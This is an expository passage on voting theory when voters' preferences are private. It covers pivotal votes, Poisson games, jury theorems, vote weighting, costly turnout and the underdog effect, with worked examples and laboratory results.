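# Voting when preferences are private: does the majority's choice win under different participation and delegation rules?

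## What does it mean that voters' preferences are private?

Voting theory studies how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. The simplest case is a majority vote between two alternatives. If everybody votes, the alternative with more supporters wins. In practice, some people don't vote, and some rules let people pass an unused vote to somebody else, so the number of votes an alternative gets can differ from its number of supporters. How often that happens depends on what people do, and they have to act without knowing what the others want. A preference is private when only the person who holds it knows it, and everyone else has to rely on probabilities.

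### The basic model

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together without a central operator. Suppose its stakeholders, the people who own its currency, must vote on whether to accept a change to the software. Most want the change, but some may want to block it because they hope to disrupt the system. Nobody can tell which stakeholders these are, since they can behave well until the vote. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider (2021) start from this kind of situation in *Vote Delegation and Misbehavior* and call the two groups well-behaving and misbehaving agents. They also note that few people vote, and put average turnout in votes on upgrades to Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, at 4.5 percent.

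The alternatives are acceptance (A) and rejection (B). Each person has a private type, which in the simplest version of the model is just the alternative they prefer. Each person independently prefers A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. If p is above one half, A is the ex-ante majority, the alternative each person is more likely than not to prefer before anyone's preference is known. Everyone knows p and knows that the others know it. *No Midcost Democracy* (Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada, 2025) uses the usual payoffs, in which a person gets 1 if their preferred alternative wins and 0 if it loses, minus a voting cost c if they vote. A fair coin settles ties.

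A strategy is a plan for every type a person might have, such as "vote if I favour A, stay at home if I favour B". It may include a lottery ("vote with probability 0.8"). A set of strategies is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if nobody can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own plan, where the expectation is over all the types the others might have. Most papers study type-symmetric equilibria, in which people who want the same thing follow the same plan.

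### The pivotal vote

What should a person who has decided to vote do with the ballot? Suppose the others cast a votes for A and b votes for B. An A-supporter who adds a vote for A changes the result in only two situations. At a = b, a coin toss becomes a win. At a = b − 1, a loss becomes a coin toss. Either way A's chance rises by one half. Adding a vote for B instead can only turn a win into a coin toss or a coin toss into a loss. So voting for one's favourite is never worse than voting for the other side, whatever the others do, and it is sometimes better. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant. The argument uses no beliefs about other people at all, and it applies equally to a proxy who holds five votes and can cast them all one way. (It fails with three or more alternatives, where a supporter of a hopeless candidate may do better to back a second choice.)

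Voters who can score the alternatives to show how much they care have an incentive to exaggerate. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) shows that, with two alternatives, a rule that gives nobody a reason to misreport uses only the direction of each preference, not its strength. Private information therefore affects the outcome in two ways, through who votes and through who receives delegated votes.

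The decision to vote turns on the chance of casting a pivotal vote, one that makes or breaks a tie. For an A-supporter the expected benefit is

½ × Pr(the others tie) + ½ × Pr(A is one vote behind),

and the person votes if this exceeds c. A group of two is enough to show an equilibrium at work. Let p be 0.6 and c be 0.25. My vote, if I favour A, is useless when the other person also votes for A, and it is worth one half in every other case. If A-supporters vote with probability x, the benefit to an A-supporter is ½(1 − 0.6x). By the same reasoning, the benefit to a B-supporter is ½(1 − 0.4y), where y is the probability that B-supporters vote. B-supporters always gain by voting, because even at y = 1 the benefit is 0.3. A-supporters cannot all vote, because at x = 1 their benefit would be only 0.2, less than the cost. They settle at x = 5/6, where benefit and cost are equal and each is content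 to let a lottery decide. The less common type votes more, which is the underdog effect in miniature.

Few real voters do this calculation. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) proves that an equilibrium exists even when each voter has a different way of estimating the odds of a tie, provided that every estimate falls smoothly as the expected turnout and the expected margin grow.

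### Three standards of success

"The majority wins" can mean that the ex-ante majority wins, or that the realised majority wins, so that the winner is the alternative more people favour once their types have been drawn at random. Under a third standard, the alternative with the higher total welfare should win, regardless of how many people favour it. This requires each person's type to include the strength of their preference. In a draft of *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, Krishna and Morgan (2012) give each person a direction, which is the alternative they prefer, and an intensity, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how much that outcome is worth to them.

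Take three people, each of whom favours A with probability 0.6. Winning is worth 0.4 to an A-supporter and 1 to a B-supporter.

| Supporters | Probability | Ex-ante majority | Realised majority | Higher total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for A | 0.216 | A | A | A (1.2 against 0) |
| 2 for A, 1 for B | 0.432 | A | A | B (1 against 0.8) |
| 1 for A, 2 for B | 0.288 | A | B | B (2 against 0.4) |
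| 3 for B | 0.064 | A | B | B (3 against 0) |

All the standards agree in barely a fifth of cases. Most likely, two voters mildly prefer one alternative and the third strongly prefers the other. If all three vote, the realised majority always wins, but the ex-ante majority wins with probability 0.648, and the alternative with higher total welfare wins with probability 0.568.

With independent types, the ex-ante and realised majorities become more likely to coincide as the group grows, because the share of A-supporters settles near p. Suppose instead that types are correlated through shared news, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person favours A with probability 0.9 if the news is good and 0.3 if it is bad. Before the news, each person favours A with probability 0.6, so A is the ex-ante majority. Yet B has the larger following about half the time, even in a very large group.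 Correlation also makes a person's own preference a clue to other people's, which violates the assumption that everybody holds the same beliefs.

However many people vote, the majority's choice can differ from the one that gives the highest welfare. Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles (2018) point out in *When Costly Voting is Beneficial* that when voting is free, everybody votes and each vote counts equally, however much the voter cares about the result. A 51 percent majority that barely cares can therefore defeat a 49 percent minority that cares a great deal. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, shows how little the result of a compulsory vote reveals about welfare. He supposes that an observer knows average welfare under the status quo, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of people who prefer a proposed change. The possible values of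 average welfare under the change always include its value under the status quo, so the observer cannot tell which policy is better. A planner who wants to minimize the largest possible mistake should adopt the change only if its vote share exceeds average welfare under the status quo. If that welfare is 0.7, a 60 percent vote for the change is not enough.

Manski also quotes two scholars who are more optimistic. The social choice theorist Marcus Pivato considered it a mild assumption that the majority's choice maximises welfare. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued in 1977 that people who care little are less likely to vote, so turnout reflects intensity. Krishna and Morgan's draft proves a version of Ely's argument for large elections with voluntary, costly voting. Even if 90 percent favour A, the other 10 percent win if they care more than nine times as much, because they turn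 out at a rate more than nine times as high. In the published version, Krishna and Morgan (2015), the result requires conditions on how values, costs and the size of the electorate vary, and without them the alternative with lower welfare can win. When turnout reflects intensity, the alternative that most people favour can also lose, as A does in this example.

### Poisson games

To estimate the probability of a tie, a voter must also have a belief about how many other voters there are. The size of an electorate is rarely known, and assuming a fixed size complicates the algebra because the vote totals then depend on each other. With exactly 100 people, for example, 60 A-supporters imply 40 B-supporters. Myerson (1998), in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*, proposed treating the number of players as random, with a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is n, the probability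 of exactly k players is e^(−n) n^k / k!. This distribution has two convenient properties.

The vote totals of the two sides are independent. To see why, multiply the probability of a + b players by the probability that exactly a of them favour A. The factor (a + b)! cancels, and what remains splits into a product:

Pr(a, b) = [e^(−np) (np)^a / a!] × [e^(−n(1−p)) (n(1−p))^b / b!].

The number of A-supporters is Poisson with mean np, the number of B-supporters is Poisson with mean n(1 − p), and the two numbers are independent. If each A-supporter independently votes with probability x, the number of votes for A is also Poisson, with mean npx.

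The other property, which Myerson calls environmental equivalence, is that a player's beliefs about the number of other players match an outsider's beliefs about the total number of players. This isn't true of every distribution. Suppose an electorate has either 10 or 30 members with equal probability, so an outsider expects 20. Someone who learns they are a member should consider 30 three times as likely as 10, because the larger electorate includes three times as many people, and so should expect 24 others. If the electorate is fixed at 20, a member expects 19 others. In general, if an outsider gives probability Q(k) to there being exactly k members, and n is the expected number of members, a member should give probability Q(m + 1) × (m + 1) / n to having m others. Substituting the Poisson formula for Q gives e^(−n) n^m / m!, which is the same as the outsider's formula, because the evidence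 that the group is large exactly offsets leaving oneself out of the count.

Myerson proved that Poisson games are the only games in which people's actions are independent in this way and environmental equivalence holds. Some papers assume less. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (2025), for instance, requires only that all players hold the same belief about the others, even if an outsider's belief would differ.

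Together, the properties mean that a voter only has to consider two independent random numbers, the vote totals for A and B. With 20 people expected, p at 0.6 and everybody voting, these totals have means of 12 and 8. For any one person, the probability that the other people's votes tie is 0.061. The probability that A is one vote behind is 0.048, and the probability that B is one vote behind is 0.072. A vote is therefore worth 0.054 to an A-supporter and 0.066 to a B-supporter, so neither would vote if voting had a cost of 0.1.

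The Poisson model is convenient, but it allows little uncertainty about the size of a large electorate. If the expected size is one million, the actual size typically differs by only about a thousand. The model also assumes that voters know p exactly. Krishna and Morgan's published paper allows far more uncertainty about the size of the electorate for this reason.

### Private preferences and the jury setting

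Much of the best-known theory of voting is instead about groups whose members all want the same thing, such as a correct verdict, but may judge the facts differently. The Marquis de Condorcet studied this case in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), he showed that if each member is independently right with the same probability above one half, a majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1.

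The jury setting uses the same arithmetic as the private model, except that p is now the chance that a person's evidence points to the correct alternative, and "A has more supporters" becomes "more people have correct evidence". *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider, 2021) applies its results on delegation to juries this way. This works as long as people's evidence is independent and they vote as it suggests. Independence is doubtful even with secret ballots, because jurors hear the same witnesses and can all be misled by the same one.

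We also can't safely assume that people vote as their own evidence suggests. A juror on a panel of nine may believe the defendant is guilty but reason that her vote matters only if the others split four to four. In that case, four competent people lean towards innocence, so innocence is more likely than she thought, and she votes to acquit. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that sincere voting by everyone need not be an equilibrium for this reason. When preferences are private, a tie among the others shows a voter that many people disagree with her, but it gives her no reason to change what she wants.

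In the jury setting, even the size of the electorate can be evidence. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2022), in *Information aggregation in Poisson elections*, study votes in which the expected number of voters depends on which alternative is correct. A vote is more likely to be pivotal when few people vote, so voters who assume their vote is pivotal lean towards the alternative that is correct when expected turnout is low. In some equilibria, that alternative almost surely wins a large election, whether or not it is correct.

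Private preferences also change why people abstain. A poorly informed juror may abstain to leave the decision to people who know more, a dilemma that *Aggregating Information by Voting* describes. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Voluntary voting*, find that letting people abstain restores sincere voting in their version of the jury model. With private preferences, nobody defers to the other side's expertise, and people abstain to avoid the cost of voting. Likewise, a juror who delegates a vote need only find someone competent, while a blockchain stakeholder has to worry that the proxy wants the opposite outcome.

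Many real decisions mix the two settings, with camps that want different things and are also unsure of the facts. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (2024) studies a case where the two camps would make opposite choices if they knew the facts. It looks for equilibria that hold up even when groups of voters can change their plans together. In a large electorate, any such equilibrium very probably produces the outcome the larger camp would choose if fully informed. But no such equilibrium exists if that camp's share of the voters is 1/(2M) or less, where M measures how reliably its members' evidence can guide their votes. If M is 0.8, for example, the larger camp must have more than 62.5 percent of the voters for such an equilibrium to exist.

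## How often does the majority win if everyone votes?

When everybody votes, the realised majority wins unless there is a tie, but the ex-ante majority can lose. How often it loses depends on p and the number of people, n.

The probability that exactly k people favour A is C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. When n is odd, A's winning probability is the sum of these terms for all k above n/2. With p at 0.6, it rises from 0.648 with three people, as in the earlier example, to 0.753 with 11 and 0.979 with 101. When n is even, A also gets half the probability of a tie, and A's winning probability is the same as with one person fewer. For example, two people choose A with probability 0.36 + ½ × 0.48 = 0.6, the same as one person, and 12 people choose A with the same probability as 11.

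In a close contest, the majority's choice wins reliably only if the group is much larger. If p is 0.51, A wins with probability 0.58 among 101 people, and it takes about 10,000 people to reach 0.98. The expected margin grows in proportion to n, while its random variation grows only with the square root of n, so if the lead is one tenth as large, it takes a hundred times as many voters to give A the same chance of winning.

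If the size of the electorate is random, A's probability of winning is the average of the binomial result over all possible sizes. In *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences*, Gersbach and colleagues get 0.814 for a Poisson electorate with a mean of 20 and p = 0.6. An electorate of exactly 20 gives the same figure to three decimals.

### Equal and unequal votes

Shareholders and blockchain stakeholders often hold different numbers of votes, and delegation also changes voting weights. If types are independent and everyone has the same p, equal weights give the ex-ante majority at least as good a chance of winning as any other weights. Gersbach and colleagues prove this by pairing each set of supporters with its complement.

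If the group is split into two camps, S and everyone else, either S favours A and the rest favour B, or the reverse. The camp with more votes wins, so A wins in exactly one of these two cases, ties aside. If S has s members, the first case has probability p^s (1 − p)^(n−s) and the second has probability p^(n−s) (1 − p)^s. When p is above one half, the more likely case is the one in which the larger camp favours A. With equal weights, A therefore wins in the more likely case for every such split. Unequal weights change this only when a smaller camp has more votes than a larger one, and A then wins in the less likely case instead.

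Ties don't change the conclusion. If two camps hold the same number of votes, A wins half the time in each case, and the average of the two cases' probabilities can't exceed the larger one. If the camps have the same number of members, both cases are equally likely, so it doesn't matter which one A wins.

With five voters and p = 0.6, each pair of voters whose votes outweigh those of the other three lowers A's probability of winning by 0.6³ × 0.4² − 0.6² × 0.4³, or about 0.012.

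| Votes held by the five people | Smaller camps that can win | A's winning probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | None | 0.683 |
| 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | None | 0.683 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | The two people with 2 votes | 0.671 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | The largest holder with any one other | 0.636 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | The largest holder, alone or with one other | 0.600 |

Slightly unequal votes don't change the result, as the second row shows, because any three people still outvote the other two. If one person holds more than half the votes, A wins with probability p, as if nobody else had voted. Gersbach, Schneider and Shahkar (2024) prove in *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains* that this is the worst set of weights for the ex-ante majority.

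The 2021 paper states its theorem for every p between 0 and 1, but the proof works only when p is at least one half. Below that, B is the favourite and the inequality reverses. At p = 0.4, three equal voters choose A with probability 0.352, while a single dominant voter chooses A with probability 0.4. The theorem also compares only rules that treat the alternatives alike. A rule that always picked A would make A win more often, but it would ignore the votes.

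If people differ in their chance of favouring A, the more likely case in the same pairing is the one in which A's camp has the larger sum of log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is person i's probability of favouring A, so these logarithms are the best weights. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give this result for juries and credit a proof to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. Their example has two members who are right with probability 0.9 and three who are right with probability 0.6. Simple majority is right with probability 0.877, which is worse than letting one of the better members decide alone. If the two better members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't, the probability rises to 0.927. These weights favour competent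 members in a jury, but when preferences are private they give more weight to the people most likely to want A, which is hard to defend as a way of finding out what the group wants.

### The chance of getting one's way

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, made an older argument for equal votes that does not involve a favourite. He asked how many members of a committee should have to agree before a policy passes, and judged each rule by how often a member gets their way when nobody knows what future proposals will be. In a committee of five whose members are equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, a member gets their way under simple majority if at least two of the other four agree, which has probability 11/16, or 0.69. The probability is 0.63 if a policy needs four votes and 0.53 if it needs all five. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem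 on majority rule*, proved that simple majority is the only such rule that minimises a typical member's chance of being on the losing side.

Rae also noticed that three of the five voters could do better by agreeing on a common position among themselves and then voting as a bloc. Each of the three would get their way with probability 0.75. But the probability for the other two would drop to 0.5, and the average over all five would fall from 0.69 to 0.65.

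The general version of this result does not assume independence. For any set of preferences, majority rule pleases at least as many people as the opposite decision would. Since this is true in every case, it is also true on average, whatever the probabilities of the cases. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, call the result the Rae-Taylor-Fleurbaey theorem. The full theorem also covers rules that give people unequal weights. Such a rule maximises the sum of people's chances of getting their way, with each chance multiplied by that person's weight.

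### When preferences move together

The equal-weights theorem, by contrast, does depend on independence. Suppose five people each favour A with probability 0.6, but three of them live together and always want the same thing. With equal votes, the household decides the outcome, so A wins with probability 0.6. If each member of the household has only a third of a vote, the vote is equivalent to one among three independent voters, and A's probability rises to 0.648. But the expected number of people who get their way falls from 4.04 to 3.80, as the Rae-Taylor-Fleurbaey theorem implies. When preferences are correlated, a rule that makes the ex-ante majority more likely to win can therefore satisfy fewer people on average.

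Uncertainty about p has a larger effect and, like shared news, makes people's preferences correlated. Suppose p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, so each person still favours A with probability 0.6.

| People voting | A's winning probability if p is 0.6 | A's winning probability if p is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.640 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.702 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.749 |
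| Very many | 1 | 0.750 |

In a large electorate, A loses if p is below one half, which happens here a quarter of the time. Adding voters removes sampling variation but can't remove this risk.

Adding voters can even make the favourite less likely to win. Let p be 0.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.45 with probability 0.6. Each person favours A with probability 0.63, so a single voter picks A 63 percent of the time. A million voters pick A only 40 percent of the time, because B has a small lead the other 60 percent of the time. Shapley and Grofman show that when types are correlated but people are interchangeable, simple majority gives A the best chance if, for every k above n/2, A is more likely than B to have exactly k supporters. The pairing proof then works as before. The example above violates this condition, but it holds when p is spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8. Equal votes are then still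 best for A, although they can't raise its probability of winning above 0.75.

A planner may not know how preferences are distributed. Nakada and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for this case: at least one person should have a better than even chance of getting their way. Unanimity can fall far short of this. If exactly one member, chosen at random, objects to each proposal, no proposal passes and each of the n members gets their way with probability 1/n. In a group with an odd number of members, simple majority is the only rule that treats everyone alike and meets the requirement under every possible distribution. With an even number, no rule that treats everyone alike can do this, because of ties, so one person needs a casting vote.

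### Strength of preference

Rae set strength of preference aside because he thought the problem theoretically intractable, but the solution is fairly simple for people who are alike before their types are known. Suppose an A-supporter gains a on average if A wins, and a B-supporter gains b on average if B wins. If k of n people favour A, choosing A is better for the group when ka exceeds (n − k)b, that is, when k exceeds n × b / (a + b). Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, show that no rule under which people report their preferences honestly yields higher expected welfare than a vote with this threshold.

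In the earlier example of three people, winning was worth 0.4 to an A-supporter and 1 to a B-supporter. The formula gives a threshold of 2.14 votes, so A should need all three, which lowers its probability of winning from 0.648 to 0.216. With 101 such people, A would need 73 votes and would win less than 1 percent of the time, despite being the ex-ante majority. If a and b are equal, the threshold is half the votes and simple majority is best, however much individuals differ around the average.

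Even the best threshold can perform poorly. In *Garbled Elections*, Schmitz and Tröger (2006) study the worst case for a large population voting on a public project, and find that the result can be essentially no better than deciding at random. The number of supporters is a poor guide to total welfare when expected gains and losses nearly cancel. The conditions that rule out this failure include an expected project value that stays away from zero.

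People asked how much they care have an incentive to exaggerate. If people's preferences are independent, a rule that keeps reports honest must give every reported strength the same average effect on the outcome. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, use this to show that a person's expected welfare depends only on how often they get their way, which is Rae's criterion. Simple majority is then the best of all rules that keep reports honest and treat people alike. Their model assumes that each alternative is equally likely to attract a preference of any given strength. According to *Efficient Voting with Penalties*, a designer who can use penalties to elicit how strongly people feel still ends up with a weighted majority rule.

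Weighting votes can help when some people predictably have more at stake. Azrieli and Kim (2014) show in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* that the best weights are people's expected gains from getting their way. Azrieli (2015), in *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"*, measures what a group loses by keeping votes equal. Suppose three people have stakes of 4, 1 and 1, and each favours A with probability p = 0.6. Expected welfare, counted as the winners' stakes minus the losers', is highest when the person with the most at stake decides alone. It is then 4.08, compared with 3.12 under equal votes, which is 24 percent lower. At p = 0.9 the loss is only 7 percent, because the three people usually agree. Letting one person decide again raises welfare but makes the ex-ante majority less likely to win, with its probability of winning at p = 0.6 falling from 0.648 to 0.6.

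A rule that must treat everyone alike can sometimes use members' reports of how strongly they feel to identify who has high stakes. Azrieli and colleagues construct a case in which two members nearly always gain 10 or lose 100 from a reform, while a third nearly always gains or loses 1. The best ordinary rule requires unanimity and yields expected welfare of about 2.6. A rule that also passes the reform on reports of 10, 10 and −1 yields about 5. To stop the third member from exaggerating a small loss, this rule also passes the reform if all three report −100. A third member who exaggerates therefore blocks the reform when the other two want it, but causes it to pass when they both oppose it. This works only if everyone knows the exact distribution of preferences. The advantage disappears if honesty must be each member's best choice whatever the others report.

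Majority rule can also fail among people who have the same prospects before learning their preferences, if those in the minority tend to care more. In a simplified version of an example by Schmitz and Tröger, three people face one of two equally likely situations. In one, each person independently has a 90 percent chance of mildly favouring A, with a stake of 1, and a 10 percent chance of strongly favouring B, with a stake of 3. In the other, A and B are swapped. After a two-to-one vote, there is a 90 percent chance that the dissenter has 3 at stake and the two winners have 2 in total. Otherwise, the winners have 6 in total and the dissenter has 1. On average, the majority's choice is worse for the group than the dissenter's by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. Before learning their preferences, all three would therefore expect to do better if a coin toss settled every split vote.

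The example works because a person who strongly favours B should expect the others to favour A. In many decisions, a person with a strong preference should instead expect the others to share it. Schmitz and Tröger mention a possible military threat, which would make everyone more inclined to favour higher defence spending. If a stronger preference for one alternative never makes similar preferences among the others less likely, simple majority is the best of the rules that treat people alike and make honesty each person's best choice whatever the others do.

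## Who turns out when voting has a cost, and does the majority still win?

Voting takes time, and people have less reason to vote when their vote is unlikely to matter. Supporters of the favourite can more easily rely on each other to vote than supporters of the underdog can, so differences in turnout tend to shrink the majority's lead. Depending on how burdensome voting is and for whom, the lead can shrink slightly, disappear or reverse.

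### When everyone pays the same cost

In this example, a Poisson electorate has an expected 600 A-supporters and 400 B-supporters, and voting has a cost c of 0.05 for everyone, a twentieth of the value of winning. As before, a person votes if half the probability of casting a pivotal vote exceeds c, and is indifferent if they are equal.

Let a and b be the expected numbers of votes for A and B. By the Poisson formula, a result of k votes for A and k + 1 for B is b/a times as likely as the reverse. This holds for every k, so A is b/a times as likely to be one vote behind as one vote ahead. Exact ties matter equally to both sides, so supporters of A and B benefit equally from voting only if a = b. Since everyone has the same cost, only then can both groups be indifferent between voting and abstaining. Each alternative then wins half the time, even though A has 200 more supporters. Gersbach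 and colleagues call this a coin-toss equilibrium in *No Midcost Democracy*.

If μ is the expected number of votes on each side, indifference requires

c = ½ e^(−2μ) [I₀(2μ) + I₁(2μ)].

I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions, which are infinite sums. Here the terms of I₀ correspond to ties (0–0, 1–1, 2–2 and so on), and the terms of I₁ correspond to results in which the voter's own side is one vote short (0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and so on).

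At c = 0.05 the solution is μ = 31.7, so about 32 people vote on each side, or 5.3 percent of A's supporters and 7.9 percent of B's. The 600 A-supporters would win easily if they all voted, but each prefers to leave voting to the others. If more of them voted, A would take the lead, and another vote for A would be pivotal too rarely to be worth the cost of 0.05.

Unless μ is very small, the right-hand side of the formula is close to 1/(2√(πμ)), which gives μ ≈ 1/(4πc²). This doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, so with 600,000 A-supporters and 400,000 B-supporters there are still about 32 votes on each side, and only one person in 16,000 votes. Halving the cost roughly quadruples the number of votes. At c = 0.02, about 199 people vote on each side, which is a third of the 600 A-supporters in the original electorate and half of the 400 B-supporters. Below a cost of about 0.014, all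 400 B-supporters vote. More A-supporters vote as the cost falls further, so A becomes the likelier winner.

The coin-toss election leaves everyone exactly as well off as tossing a coin without a vote would. People who stay at home get their way half the time. Voting raises that chance by 0.05, but the voting cost of 0.05 cancels the gain.

### When costs differ

Voting costs vary from person to person, since some people live next to a polling station and others would lose an hour's pay. *Turnout and Power Sharing* (Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey, 2014) models this by giving each person a private cost drawn from the same distribution, which starts at zero and has no gaps. People vote if their cost is below the expected benefit of voting.

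The majority's choice, A, then keeps part of its lead over B. Suppose instead that B's expected vote were at least as large as A's. A vote for A would be pivotal at least as often as a vote for B, so the turnout rate among A's supporters would be at least as high. Since A has more supporters, its expected vote would then be larger, which contradicts the assumption, so A must lead. A vote for B is therefore pivotal more often, and B's supporters turn out at a higher rate, but not high enough to close the gap.

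In a large electorate, if A's expected vote is R times B's, a vote for B is about √R times as likely to be pivotal as a vote for A. When voting costs are spread evenly from zero, turnout is proportional to the benefit of voting, so B-supporters' turnout rate is also about √R times A-supporters'. If A has r times as many supporters as B, then R = r^(2/3), and this underdog effect makes B's turnout rate r^(1/3) times A's. With a 60 to 40 split, B-supporters vote at a rate about 14 percent higher than A-supporters, and A still gets 57 percent of the votes. B-supporters would need a rate 50 percent higher to tie.

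The table solves the model for p = 0.6 and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Expected electorate | Expected votes for A and B | Turnout | A's winning probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 and 18 | 4.2% | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 68 and 52 | 1.2% | 0.93 |
| 100,000 | 143 and 109 | 0.25% | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 239 and 183 | 0.04% | 0.997 |

If everyone voted, A would be almost certain to win even with 1,000 people. When voting is voluntary, A loses about a fifth of the time at that size and is almost certain to win only in much larger electorates.

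As the electorate grows, each vote is less likely to be pivotal, and only people with very low costs still vote. The size of the offset therefore depends on how many such people there are. If the share of people with a cost below c is c^k, where k = 1 is the even spread above, the same reasoning makes B's turnout rate r^(k/(k+2)) times A's. At k = 0.2, about 40 percent of people have costs below 0.01, and in a large electorate A gets 59 percent of the votes, almost as high as its share of supporters. At k = 8, fewer than half a percent of people have costs below one half, and A's share of the votes falls to 52 percent. A's probability of winning still approaches 1 as the electorate grows, but it takes a far larger electorate to get close.

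The offset is complete if voting costs everyone at least some positive amount. *Is mandatory voting better than voluntary voting?* (Krasa and Polborn, 2009) studies this case. If the minimum cost is 0.05, a vote must be worth at least 0.05 to somebody even in an electorate of a million, so the expected number of votes cannot grow without limit. Only people whose cost is barely above the minimum vote, so supporters of both sides again have practically the same cost, and the result is the coin toss with 32 votes a side. A blockchain that charges a fee for every vote would fit this case, unless some of its stakeholders enjoy taking part.

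At the other extreme, some people may like voting or find it costless. In a very large electorate, only these people vote, and they do so however small their chance of changing the result, so the underdog effect disappears. The majority then wins if most of these people support it. Palfrey and Rosenthal's 1985 model, the starting point for much of this work, allows for such voters and lets costs differ between the two sides. Herrera and colleagues therefore point out that whether the underdog effect fully offsets the majority's advantage depends on particular assumptions about costs.

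Differences in cost between the sides can also defeat the majority. *A unified analysis of rational voting with private values and group-specific costs* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2010) proves that the outcome in a large electorate depends entirely on the people with the lowest cost on each side. Suppose the lowest cost is 0.05 among A-supporters and 0.04 among B-supporters. In equilibrium a vote for A must be worth 0.05 and a vote for B 0.04, which requires A to be behind. The solution is about 9 expected votes for A and 15 for B, so B wins about 86 percent of the time, even if nine people in ten favour A. *Large Electorates and Decisive Minorities* (Campbell, 1999) also shows how the people with the most to gain relative to their costs can decide a large election against the majority's wishes.

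All these models take the two alternatives as given. In Ledyard's 1984 model, by contrast, candidates choose their positions knowing that voting is costly. As Wolf and Meir (2026) summarise in *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model*, both candidates adopt the position that maximises welfare, and nobody votes because the candidates no longer differ. This result doesn't apply when the alternatives are fixed, as in a vote on a software change.

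### When one side cares more

Stronger preferences affect turnout in the same way as lower costs, because people compare the two. Krishna and Morgan use this to show why voluntary voting favours the alternative with higher total welfare. Let costs again be spread evenly from zero. Turnout on each side is then proportional to its supporters' average stake multiplied by the chance that their vote swings the result, so

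(votes for A) / (votes for B) = (welfare from A / welfare from B) × (benefit of an A vote / benefit of a B vote).

The welfare from each alternative is the share of people who support it times their average stake. The last ratio compares the benefit of a vote for A with that of a vote for B when the two voters have equal stakes. Suppose A offers more welfare but its expected vote is no larger than B's. A vote for A would then be pivotal at least as often as a vote for B, so the right-hand side would exceed 1 while the left-hand side would not, which is a contradiction. The alternative with higher welfare must therefore have the larger expected vote, whatever the size of the electorate.

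This alternative need not be the majority's choice. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the expected electorate is 100 people, and two thirds of them favour A. Winning is worth 1/3 to an A-supporter and 1 to a B-supporter, and voting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1/3. Solving the equations gives turnout of about 10 percent among A-supporters and 25 percent among B-supporters. The expected vote is about 8.4 for B and 6.4 for A, and B wins about 70 percent of the time despite having half as many supporters.

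As the electorate grows, the alternative with higher welfare becomes nearly certain to win, even if voting costs are not evenly spread. Only people with costs close to zero vote, and any smooth distribution that includes such people is roughly even over that short range. The share of people who vote falls towards zero, but more slowly than the electorate grows, so the expected number of votes keeps rising. The lead of the alternative with higher welfare eventually outgrows the random variation in the count.

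The draft assumes that voting costs have the same distribution on both sides. If B-supporters' costs were half those of A-supporters, B would gain as many votes as if its supporters cared twice as much, and its victory would no longer be evidence of higher welfare. The published version by Krishna and Morgan also relies on the conditions mentioned earlier.

Supermajority rules have an unexpectedly strong effect when turnout is voluntary. If A needs two thirds of the votes to win, it needs the support of two thirds of the people under compulsory voting, but 80 percent under voluntary voting with equal stakes. The higher threshold makes a vote for B pivotal about twice as often as a vote for A when the contest is close, because one vote can turn a clear victory for A into a clear defeat. B-supporters are therefore more likely to vote, and they also need fewer votes to win. The draft shows that,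 in welfare terms, the rule gives a B-supporter's stake four times the weight of an A-supporter's.

If everyone knows which alternative has more support and stakes are equal, there may be little reason to vote. *Generalized majority rules* (Faravelli and Man, 2020) finds that as the electorate grows, every voting rule eventually produces lower welfare than choosing the alternative expected to have majority support, because an election almost always selects the same alternative but adds the cost of voting. In practice, somebody would have to know how likely voters are to favor each alternative and be trusted to report it honestly.

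### Testing the underdog effect

Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, tested the theory in a laboratory at UCLA. In some of their elections, nine students formed groups of five and four, or six and three. Each student knew the group sizes and their own cost of voting, a random number of points up to 55, but not the others' costs. Members of the group with more votes received 100 points each, and in a tie everyone received 50. Herrera and colleagues later ran the same kind of election at Caltech with smaller minorities and lower costs. The table gives turnout in the smaller group, then the larger one.

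| Group sizes | Highest cost | Predicted turnout | Observed turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 (UCLA) | 55 | 46% and 45% | 48% and 45% |
| 3 and 6 (UCLA) | 55 | 41% and 37% | 44% and 40% |
| 2 and 7 (Caltech) | 55 | 38% and 30% | 33% and 28% |
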